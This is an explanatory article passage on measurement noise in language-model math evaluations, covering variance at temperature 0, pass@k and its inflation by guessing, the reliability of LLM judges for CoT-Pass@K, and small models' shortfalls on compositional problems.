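Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model's pass rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is 1/12, and the prediction variance, which repeated attempts can remove, is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pass rate becomes 0 or 1. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated attempts. In other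 cases, lowering the temperature also changes the average score.

Scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each main test 30 times. In a separate experiment, they found about as much variation at temperature 0 as at 0.7. They suspect causes such as how a provider groups requests for processing. They also compared smaller and larger versions of three OpenAI models and found that the larger one had a higher average score and varied less from run to run.

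If open-weight families followed the same pattern, small models would need more repeated runs than large ones. But how much a model's score varies from run to run also depends on the score itself, and the variation tends to be greatest near 50%. This may be why DeepSeek's 7B model varied more than its 1.5B model on AIME 2024 and less on AMC 2023.

### Uncertainty that repeated runs miss

The spread of scores across many reruns of a test measures only the prediction noise. This is enough to compare two models on those exact problems, but not to tell which is better at competition mathematics in general.

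The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, bases its error bars on repeated runs alone. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models could be told apart using those error bars, but none could when the error bars also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software through which the models worked.

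He found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two other studies, one on safety and one on political ideology. Both used AI models as judges, and much of the error missed in the safety study came from disagreement between judges. Those percentages don't apply to math tests with an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for only 2.7%.

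Prompts can still matter a lot if they affect how a model delivers its answer. Messing left out one MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. If he had marked those responses wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

His results also suggest how to divide a fixed number of attempts between new problems and repeats. On MMLU, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used more questions first. With *N* problems and *K* attempts at each, for a total of *M* = *NK* attempts, the squared standard error is (*K* × data variance + prediction variance)/*M*, which is smallest when *K* is 1. This is because new problems reduce both kinds of noise, while repeated attempts reduce only the prediction variance. Repetition is worthwhile when there are no more problems to use, as with AIME, or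 when the evaluator wants to know the pass rate on each problem.

Miller gives a formula for the number of problems a test needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (data variance + prediction variance/*K*) / δ²,

where δ is the true gap that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. In one of his examples, with no prediction noise and a data variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 970 problems. In another, with 198 problems and substantial prediction noise, going from one attempt to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

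For 30 AIME problems, under the assumptions of that second example, the formula gives a detectable gap of 34 points with one attempt per problem and 17 points with 64. Two models from one family probably agree more closely than he assumes. But even if the difference between their pass rates had a standard deviation of only 15 points from problem to problem, the detectable gap would be about 8 points. So even with 64 attempts per problem, the 5.6-point gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B is weak evidence on its own that the larger model is better at such problems in general.

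Treating those 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems as 1,920 separate results would be a mistake, because it would give each model a standard error of about 1 point, as if the exam had 1,920 different problems.

The same mistake can happen when questions come in related groups. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school math problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while accounting for the groups gave 1.62. This made the test about as informative as 700 unrelated questions. Accounting for groups multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator who makes several versions of each math problem by changing the names and numbers should also treat all versions of a problem as one group.

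Rerunning a finished model also can't show how much retraining would change its results. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) addressed this by pre-training ten models from different random seeds and fine-tuning each five times. After accounting for this variation, it still found that the larger models were not better on every example. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more statistically significant differences than chance would predict on one test and fewer on another.

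### From averages to single problems

An average over hundreds of problems is more reliable than the result on a single problem because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the small model's pass rate on a problem is 0.6 and the large model's is 0.7. If each makes one attempt, there is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that only the large model solves it and an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that only the small one does.

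Among 100 such problems, an evaluator would find about 28 that only the large model solved and might conclude that the small model can't solve them, although it solves each of them more than half the time. On a second attempt at those 28, the large model would solve about 20 and the small one about 17, so the gap would fall from 100 percentage points to 10.

Picking the problems with the largest gap between the two models favors those on which the large model was lucky and the small one unlucky. The luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt, so the gap shrinks, an effect known as regression to the mean.

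More attempts help, but small differences on one problem are still very hard to measure. By the same kind of calculation as for whole tests, an evaluator would need about 350 attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a pass rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7. Studies of individual problems therefore tend to look for large gaps. Lin and Huang, for example, required a difference of at least 0.6 over ten runs.

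If both models have a pass rate of 0.5, the number of successes by the large model plus the number of failures by the small one behaves like the number of heads in 20 fair coin tosses. The large model leads by six or more when this total is at least 16, which has a probability of 6,196/1,048,576, or about 0.6%. In a pool of 1,000 such problems, about six would pass the filter by chance.

The filter still exaggerates the size of the gap. Suppose the small model's true pass rate is 0.3 and the large model's is 0.7, a gap of 40 points. About 24% of such problems would pass the filter, and their average measured gap would be 66 points. In a new set of runs on the same problems, the average gap would fall back to about 40.

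The remedy is to select problems with one set of runs and measure the gap with another. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which studies how answers change when users switch between commercial models, chose its tests this way. It screened 11 candidate tests with ten attempts per question and kept the screening results out of the main analysis. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) addresses the same problem in leaderboards by picking the best model on half of a test's tasks and scoring that model on the other half.

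An evaluator with ten runs of each model could use five to select the problems with a large gap between the models, and the other five to measure that gap. The second measurement would be fair for the selected problems, but it wouldn't represent the whole test.

Comparing a model with itself is another useful check. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because the true difference between two samples from the same model is zero. On problems where the small model's pass rate is 0.6, its first attempt would succeed and its second fail 24% of the time, which is not much lower than the 28% of problems that only the large model solved.

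## Unable or unreliable: what repeated attempts show

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the tenth attempt. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model's pass rate on a problem is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With enough attempts, even a very low pass rate gives a high chance of success. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

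| Pass rate | 16 attempts (%) | 256 attempts (%) | 1,024 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| 2% | 27.6 | 99.4 | >99.9 |
| 1% | 14.9 | 92.4 | >99.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 22.6 | 64.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 9.7 |

Evaluators don't know the true pass rate, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator runs the model *n* times on each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* correct answers, and averages this quantity over all the problems:

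1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If one answer out of 20 is correct, half of all sets of ten attempts include it, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%. Chen and colleagues warn against putting the observed pass rate straight into the first formula, because the resulting estimate is too low on average. In this example, the pass rate of 5% would give 40%. They ran their models 200 times per problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

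### Llama 2 7B with 256 attempts

Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B this way. They fine-tuned the model on about 7,500 examples for each benchmark, then generated 256 answers to every problem at a temperature of 0.7. For MATH, they used a subset of 500 problems.

| Test | Average single answer (%) | At least one of 256 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.2 | 97.7 |
| MATH | 7.9 | 72.0 |

The researchers concluded that the 7B model already had strong mathematical ability and that its main weakness was failing to produce correct answers consistently, which they called the "instability issue." They based this partly on an assumption from earlier work that light fine-tuning does not add new abilities. They also found that using far more fine-tuning data sharply raised the share of correct answers but barely changed pass@256.

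Their paper points out that 97.7% and 72.0% are higher than the 92.0% and 42.5% reported for GPT-4 at the time. This comparison is unfair because GPT-4's scores did not come from the best of 256 answers. The two higher scores also come from the fine-tuned model, not the base model that Meta released.

### How much could be guessing

Pass@k is the same whether a model succeeds by reasoning or by luck. A model with a 1% chance of guessing a short numerical answer on each attempt has about a 92% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 attempts. Many answers in GSM8K and MATH are small whole numbers, and a model that gets part of a problem right can often narrow the range of possible answers further.

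Guessing on this scale could, in principle, account for all the extra problems that Llama 2 7B solved through repeated attempts. Suppose a model always solves 7.5% of the MATH problems and guesses at the rest, with a success rate of one in 215. It would average 7.9% on a single attempt and reach a pass@256 of 72.0%, matching the results that Li and colleagues obtained. A model that always solves 47.5% of GSM8K and guesses at the rest with a success rate of one in 82 would come within a tenth of a point of both GSM8K scores.

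Real models don't divide problems so neatly into those they always solve and those they guess at, but we can't rule out such a split from the two averages alone. The number of correct answers to each problem would be more informative, since 80 correct answers out of 256 are very unlikely to be luck, while one or two could be.

Results from much smaller models suggest that lucky answers do matter. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia-160M, about one-fortieth the size of Llama 2 7B, 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. Its score rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Such a small model is unlikely to have solved more than half of a set of competition problems by reasoning.

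On CodeContests, where each attempt is a complete program that has to pass a set of tests, all eight Pythia models failed every problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Another likely reason is that a working program is much harder to guess than a correct number.

Errors in the answer key can also produce false successes. Llama 3 70B fell short of 100% on the GSM8K sample because one reference answer was wrong. A less accurate model would be more likely to give that wrong answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, and would get credit for it.

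However, guessing can't explain all the gains from repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so guessing a final number doesn't help. The share of problems solved still rose steadily with the number of attempts, and eventually passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. When the researchers gave the 8B and 70B models equal amounts of computation, the 8B model solved more problems on the Lean test, GSM8K and MATH, because each of its attempts used less computation. The 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests.

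### Someone has to pick the right answer

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model would get if an oracle picked the best of its *k* answers. On an average MATH problem, about 20 of Llama 2 7B's 256 answers were correct. A student who didn't know the solution would have no easy way to tell the correct answers from the rest.

Two common ways to choose an answer without an answer key are to take the most frequent one or to use a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses. Brown and colleagues tried both with Llama 3 8B on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the better method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced a correct answer that the method didn't choose for more than half of the problems.

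In programming, tests can be used to select a correct answer from many attempts. A version of OpenAI's Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to select from 100. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%. Pass@k is therefore a realistic measure of performance for code and formal proofs, but usually not for ordinary math problems.

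### Is the reasoning behind the correct answers sound?

Li and colleagues marked only the final answers, so their scores don't show how much of the 72.0% came from valid solutions. For the earlier paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), researchers read 50 correct GSM8K solutions by LaMDA, a 137B model, and found only one that had reached the answer through incorrect reasoning. But any sample of correct solutions will come mostly from problems that the model solves often, so it provides little evidence about a problem that a model solved twice in 256 attempts.

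Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Reading so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they had an 8B model judge them and checked some of its verdicts manually.

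Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model can catch up with the trained one if both get enough attempts. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They concluded that base models often reach correct answers through inaccurate or incomplete reasoning.

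This conclusion depends on the judge, and there is good reason to doubt the judge's reliability. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) inserted errors into 720 correct solutions by Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often three judge models accepted each version.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (%) | Wen and colleagues' judge (%) |
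|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One wrong number in the working | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of the working. The two larger ones usually rejected a wrong final answer, but less often when the working contained the same wrong answer. They seem to have checked mainly whether the answer matched the working, not whether the mathematics was right. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted most of the wrong answers.

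The researchers didn't check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, so some may have looked like harmless slips. But there is other evidence that small judge models are easy to mislead. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B accepted more wrong answers to factual questions when it could read the reasoning behind them.

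The judges' verdicts still differ between older and newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at each problem in four sets of competition problems, with Qwen3.6 as the judge. Requiring the judge to approve the reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models by 19.7 points on average, but those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models by only 4.1. With one attempt, the reductions were 2.7 and 2.0 points.

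The more the older models relied on repeated attempts to solve a problem, the more likely the judge was to reject their reasoning. We would expect this if some of their rare successes were guesses, because a guessed answer often doesn't follow from the working, and that mismatch is the one fault the larger judges can detect fairly well. The problem also affected a larger model. On a Turkish olympiad, the reduction was 34.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 43.8 for Qwen2.5-32B.

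### Problems that survive 1,024 attempts

Another way to look for inability is to collect problems that models never solve. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) began with 53,682 problems from two public collections. They kept those with whole-number answers and removed multiple-choice questions and questions that referred to a picture, which left 34,515.

A 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 then tried each problem 16 times. The researchers randomly sampled the problems it never solved. To guard against errors in the answer key, they kept only those for which GPT-5-Mini or o4-mini-high could reproduce the reference answer in two attempts. After they removed problems that also appeared in standard tests, 184 remained.

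21 open-weight models with up to 8B parameters made 1,024 attempts at each problem. At least one model failed on 181 of the problems. All 11 models that the researchers classed as base models failed on 41, and all 21 models failed on 13. The median answer is 408 and the largest is just over a trillion, so a correct guess is much less likely than on GSM8K.

The table shows how many of the 181 problems each model left unsolved. The smaller model in each pair has 1.5B parameters and the larger 7B, except for Qwen3, where the sizes are 4B and 8B.

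| Models | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 145 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 124 | 131 |
| Qwen2.5-Math base | 115 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-Math instruction-tuned | 139 | 117 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 115 | 99 |
| Qwen3 base | 112 | 116 |
| Qwen3 finished | 67 | 52 |

The larger model left fewer problems unsolved in five of the seven pairs, but the differences are modest. In every pair, the two models failed on many problems of the same kind. These problems are not especially hard for people. The researchers used GPT-5 to rate difficulty, and the median for the set was 4 out of 10. Because they chose problems that are difficult for small models, the counts don't show what share of competition mathematics is out of the models' reach.

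A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The distilled 7B model had failed 16 times on each of the 181 problems in the set, yet it solved 82 of them when given 1,024 attempts at each.

Failing all 1,024 attempts is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish a pass rate of zero. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that with *n* attempts, any pass rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero. That study ran each model at least 16,384 times per problem for this reason. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% would fail all 1,024 attempts 36% of the time. After 1,024 failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about 0.3%.

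Mayilvahanan and colleagues stopped at 1,024 attempts partly because their curves flatten. Each additional 64 attempts solved fewer new problems than the 64 before. For nearly all the models, the score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts, with some early signs of leveling off at the end. On a logarithmic curve, going from 512 attempts to 1,024 adds as much as going from 256 to 512, but takes twice as many additional attempts. The flattening therefore mainly shows that further gains required many more attempts, not that the models had reached a limit.

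### Asking for repeated success

Pass@k gives full credit for one success among hundreds of failures, so it can't show whether a model is dependable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced a measure called G-Pass@k that requires a model to succeed in a chosen share, τ, of *k* attempts. With *n* attempts at a problem and *c* correct answers, it is

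Σ C(*c*, *j*) C(*n* − *c*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all the problems. The sum runs over every number of successes *j* from τ*k*, rounded up, to *c*. Each term is the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains exactly *j* correct ones. If τ is close to zero, one success is enough and the measure is the same as pass@k. If τ is 1, every attempt must be correct. This is a demanding standard, since a model with a pass rate of 90% on a problem will get it right 16 times in a row only about 19% of the time.

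Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on LiveMathBench, a set of recent exam and competition questions in English and Chinese, and calculated the results for 16 attempts. The last four rows show newer Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 (%) | At least 1 of 16 (%) | At least 8 of 16 (%) | All 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 68.4 | 44.1 | 28.1 |
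| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 57.6 | 74.2 | 52.7 | 27.9 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 42.4 | 83.0 | 61.9 | 25.6 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 65.6 | 88.5 | 73.0 | 48.4 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 69.8 | 90.5 | 79.9 | 51.6 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 67.7 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 54.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B leads the 7B model by 13.5 points when each gives one answer at temperature 0, but the lead disappears when they must solve each problem in all 16 attempts. On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the 7B model scores higher by that standard, 57.6% to 46.0%. Liu and colleagues concluded that larger models are not necessarily more stable.

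The sampling settings may be partly responsible. The 16-attempt results used a temperature of 1.0, and the researchers found that both Qwen2.5-Math models were unusually sensitive to high temperatures. The 72B model might well be more consistent at a lower setting.

The R1-distilled models show the opposite pattern. The 1.5B model can solve most of the problems that the 32B model can, but far less reliably. It trails by only 7 points when one correct answer in 16 is enough, but by 29 points when all 16 must be correct. On a set of 45 AIME questions, the 1.5B model solved 68.7% at least once and only 2.8% every time, while the 32B model solved 86.3% at least once and 31.3% every time.

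Results from 2026 also suggest that unreliability explains much of the gap between model sizes. When Taşaltı and colleagues allowed long responses on AIME 2026, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.4% per attempt and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 84.5%. Given 64 attempts per problem, both models solved 29 of the 30 problems (96.7%) at least once. Blind guessing is unlikely to explain this, because a model picking numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have only a 6% chance of hitting a problem's answer in 64 attempts. The 4B model's lower average on that exam therefore reflects how often it succeeds, rather than a set of problems that only the 9B model can solve.

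### Which measure to use

Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who will ask a small model a question once and use the answer. Llama 2 7B's 72.0% on MATH would be no use to a student with a homework app, because the student would get a correct answer about 8% of the time.

Pass@k suits a user who can easily check answers, such as a programmer with a set of tests or a mathematician with a proof checker, as long as *k* is a number of attempts they could realistically make. It also helps an evaluator who wants to know what other people might get out of downloadable weights. In that case, the problems should have answers that are hard to guess, or someone should read a sample of the solutions, especially to problems that the model rarely solves. Without either safeguard, pass@k is best treated as an upper limit on the share of problems that the model solved by sound reasoning.

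Repeated success matters when a model works through many problems and nobody checks each result. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 score as one that always solves the same half, but only the second can be trusted with a type of problem it is known to solve.

None of these averages shows whether a small model is unable to solve a particular problem. To show that, an evaluator needs to report how many times the model attempted the problem and how many of its answers were correct. Zero correct answers in 1,024 attempts is strong evidence that the model can't solve the problem under the test's conditions, but zero in 16 is not.

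## Reasoning errors that small models make more often

One way to find out where a model's reasoning goes wrong is to build harder problems from parts that it can already solve, since counting its failures does not show this. Hosseini and colleagues did this in 2024 with Compositional GSM, a test that joins two GSM8K problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first.

One pair begins with a problem about the last 27 unicorns in the world. A third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of those are female, so there are 6 female Scottish unicorns. The model has to use this number as X in the second problem, which is about lockers. Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's, Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Peter's is X cubic inches. Zack's is therefore 24 cubic inches, and the final answer is the size of Timothy's, 48 cubic inches.

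The researchers made 1,200 pairs of problems from the GSM8K test set. In each pair, they replaced a number in the second problem with X and ran a coded version of its solution to get the new answer. They chose pairs whose new answer was a positive whole number fairly close to the old one, which kept the arithmetic about as hard as before.

### The shortfall on paired problems

Suppose a model solves 90% of the first problems and 80% of the second ones when it gets each on its own. If success on one has nothing to do with success on the other, it should solve 90% × 80%, or 72%, of the pairs. If it solves only 50%, it has a shortfall of 22 points. Hosseini and colleagues define the gap as

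Δ = *S*<sub>comp</sub> − *S*<sub>1</sub> × *S*<sub>2</sub>,

where *S*<sub>comp</sub> is the model's accuracy on the pairs, and *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are its accuracies on the separate problems. A shortfall makes Δ negative.

The product is calculated from each model's own scores, so it already accounts for a small model's weaker performance on single problems. Independence seems a reasonable assumption because the researchers matched problems by their numbers, not their difficulty. If hard problems had been paired together by chance, a model should have scored above the product, and the true shortfalls would be even larger.

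The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models, which gave one answer per problem at temperature 0.

| Family | Smaller model | Shortfall (points) | Larger model | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B | 27.5 | 70B | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 37.3 | 27B | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | 21.9 | 72B | 2.6 |

With 1,200 pairs, the standard error of each shortfall is less than about 2 points, so the differences between sizes are much too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's shortfall is not clearly different from zero. The cheaper versions of two closed models also had larger shortfalls than the more expensive ones: 14.2 points for GPT-4o mini compared with 1.1 for GPT-4o, and 11.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash compared with 5.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

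Small models struggled with these pairs of grade-school problems even when they were good at harder mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores above 80% on MATH but solved fewer than 60% of the pairs. Size isn't the only influence, though, since NuminaMath-7B, another small model trained for mathematics, had a shortfall of 12.1 points, smaller than Gemma 2 27B's.

### Why the second problem goes wrong

Hosseini and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was that the models had memorized the answers to GSM8K's test problems during training. In that case, they should have done worse when a changed number gave a problem a new answer. Most models scored about the same on the changed problems as on the originals, so memorization probably explains little of the shortfall.

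Another possible cause was distraction. The researchers compared how often a model solved the first problem alone and as part of a pair. Nothing in the second problem affects the first answer, but several models still solved the first problem less often in the pair. Their responses often missed a detail, such as the word "each" or a quantity stated per month. Almost all the responses had a readable answer, so formatting did not cause the drop.

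The researchers then looked only at pairs in which the model had solved the first problem correctly. Many models still solved the second problem less often than when it appeared alone. To find out why, they put an unrelated problem before the second one and tested both sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The unrelated problem barely affected accuracy. The models had much more trouble when the second problem depended on the first answer, even though they had already found that answer.

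The extra text alone was therefore not the main difficulty. The models seem to have had trouble using an earlier result in a new problem. But a dependent problem also contains a letter where the ordinary version has a number, and some models may handle letters badly. Giving the models the second problem with "X = 6" already stated would separate the two explanations.

### Training can hide the weakness or cause it

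Instruction tuning raised small models' scores much more on single problems than on pairs. The table shows how many points each model gained over its base version.

| Model | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.8 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15.2 | 17.2 |

If a model's accuracy on single problems rises from 50% to 75%, its expected accuracy on pairs rises from 25% to 56%, a gain of 31 points. The small models gained far less on pairs than this kind of calculation predicts. Of the three larger models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B gained more on pairs than on single problems, but Mixtral did not.

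Tuning narrowed the gap between Llama 3 8B and 70B on GSM8K but widened it by 6.4 points on pairs, so an evaluator's conclusion about tuning would depend on the test used.

A larger model can develop the same weakness if its training is narrow enough. When the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemma 2 27B on solutions to GSM8K's training problems, its scores on single GSM8K problems and on pairs both rose at first. Between 100 and 400 training steps, its score on single problems kept rising while its score on pairs fell. This happened whether people or the model itself had written the solutions. Part of the small models' shortfall may therefore come from heavy training on GSM8K-style problems.

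### A calculation fault or a reasoning fault?

Hosseini and colleagues also asked models to solve the pairs by writing Python code. This helped the smaller model in each family more. Accuracy on pairs rose by 69% for Llama 3 8B and 2% for the 70B model, by 74% for Gemma 2 9B and 27% for the 27B model, and by 149% for Mistral 7B and 71% for Mixtral.

These are relative gains, which look larger when a model starts from a low score. A 20-point rise is a 100% gain for a model that starts at 20%, but only a 33% gain for one that starts at 60%. The advantage for small models would look smaller in percentage points.

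Python helped the small models with reasoning as well as arithmetic, so the gain doesn't mean that they had only miscalculated before. The examples in the prompt divided each solution into two functions, and the second began with the line `X = solve_q1()`, which carries the first answer into the second problem. The models had struggled with exactly this step. The experiment can't separate the effect of this line from the effect of accurate arithmetic.

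The other results point more toward reasoning. A model that often miscalculates will solve fewer single problems, which lowers the product of its scores. Poor arithmetic alone should therefore not create a shortfall, unless it gets worse in longer responses. A direct test would let the model write its solution in ordinary language but use a calculator for every operation. If the shortfall remained, arithmetic could not be the main cause.

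Small models may have different weaknesses. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open-weight models on GSM-Symbolic, which creates new versions of GSM8K problems from templates. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and the larger numbers in the new problems accounted for half of those cases. Some of those eight models had trouble with arithmetic, some with keeping track of which value belonged to which variable, and some with doing two tasks at once.

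### Combining steps in newer models

The models in Compositional GSM date from 2024 or earlier, but later experiments have found similar failures. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often a model fails a two-step task, mathematical or otherwise, when it can do both steps separately. The failure rate fell from 72% for the 1B Llama 3 model to 39% for the 405B model, and from 74% to 49% between the 1B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. The rate was no lower for Llama 3 405B than for Llama 3 70B.

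Training a model to reason at length also lowered the rate, which was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same generation. For OpenAI's models, it was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) used math problems divided into intermediate results, or milestones. The researchers tested each model on the milestones separately, then on the whole problem under two conditions: with an outline of the steps, and with both the outline and the answers to the steps. In 33% to 48% of problem families (a problem and its milestones), depending on the model, every milestone was solved but the whole problem never was. This was the largest category of failure for every model, including GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.3 70B.

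In 6% to 9% of families, GPT-OSS 20B and the Qwen models failed at least one milestone and could not solve the problem even with help. The figure was 13% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 16% for Llama 3.3 70B. So larger models also have trouble combining steps, and a newer 20B model can have fewer gaps in its basic skills than an older 70B one.

### Do larger models use constraints better?

Lin and Huang started with problems that larger models solved much more reliably than smaller ones, and looked for differences in the reasoning. Over ten runs, Qwen3-32B averaged 65.8% across their tests and Qwen3-8B averaged 59.4%. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 66.9% and GPT-OSS 20B averaged 59.5%.

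Keeping only the problems on which the larger model's pass rate was at least 0.6 higher left 21 of the original 748 math problems for Qwen3 and 53 for GPT-OSS. These problems account for only part of the larger models' advantage. Each of the 21 Qwen3 problems has a pass-rate difference between 0.6 and 1, so together they contribute between 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points to the average gap across all 748 problems. Qwen3-32B led by 2.9 to 5.1 points on the three math tests in the pool, and the rest of that lead came from problems with smaller differences.

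Lin and Huang gave Gemini 3 Pro pairs of responses to the same problem, one from each model. They asked it to identify where the smaller model first went wrong and to name two to five advantages of the larger model's reasoning. This produced about 1,900 short descriptions for Qwen3 and 2,000 for GPT-OSS. They then removed near-duplicates and used clustering software to sort the rest into six groups for each family. GPT-5.2 named the groups and helped choose among possible groupings.

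The most common theme was what Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning. The larger models tended to turn a problem's conditions into a form that ruled out wrong answers, while the smaller ones relied more on trial and error. For example, to decide whether 6*x* + 9*y* = 100 has a solution in whole numbers, a model could try one pair of values after another, or it could notice that the left side is always a multiple of 3 and 100 is not.

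In mathematics, the larger models' advantages included finding tight upper and lower bounds, using remainders to detect repeating patterns, and rewriting a problem in terms of quantities that stay the same. In programming, these models were better at tracking how each operation changed the data.

### Where the first error falls

Lin and Huang classified the smaller models' mistakes using Newman's error analysis, which divides work on a problem into five stages: reading, comprehension, transformation (turning the problem into mathematics), process skills (carrying out the steps) and encoding (writing the answer). Most first errors were in transformation or process skills.

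They also measured whether a model went wrong at the same stage each time it tried a problem. If *P<sub>i</sub>* is the share of first errors at stage *i*, their error dispersion index is

−Σ *P<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *P<sub>i</sub>* / *H*<sub>max</sub>,

where *H*<sub>max</sub> is the value of the top line when the errors are spread as evenly as possible. The index is 0 if every error falls at one stage and 1 if they are spread evenly. For ten failures, eight in process skills and two in transformation, it is 0.72/2.32, or 0.31.

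The average for math problems was 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and 0.27 for GPT-OSS 20B, and it was below 0.4 in every subject. Lin and Huang concluded that the failures came from "fundamental capability deficits" and were not random.

The index doesn't support that conclusion, because two errors at the same stage can be unrelated. A model might fail to carry a digit in one attempt, drop a minus sign in the next and copy a number wrongly in a third. All three would probably count as failures of process skills, so the index would be 0 even though the slips were random. To show a lasting deficit, the researchers would need to check whether the model repeats the same wrong step. Their chart of first errors also leaves out problems with an index above 0.4, so it shows only the more consistent failures. The math averages come from just 13 problems for Qwen3-8B and 29 for GPT-OSS 20B.

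### Testing the claim about constraints

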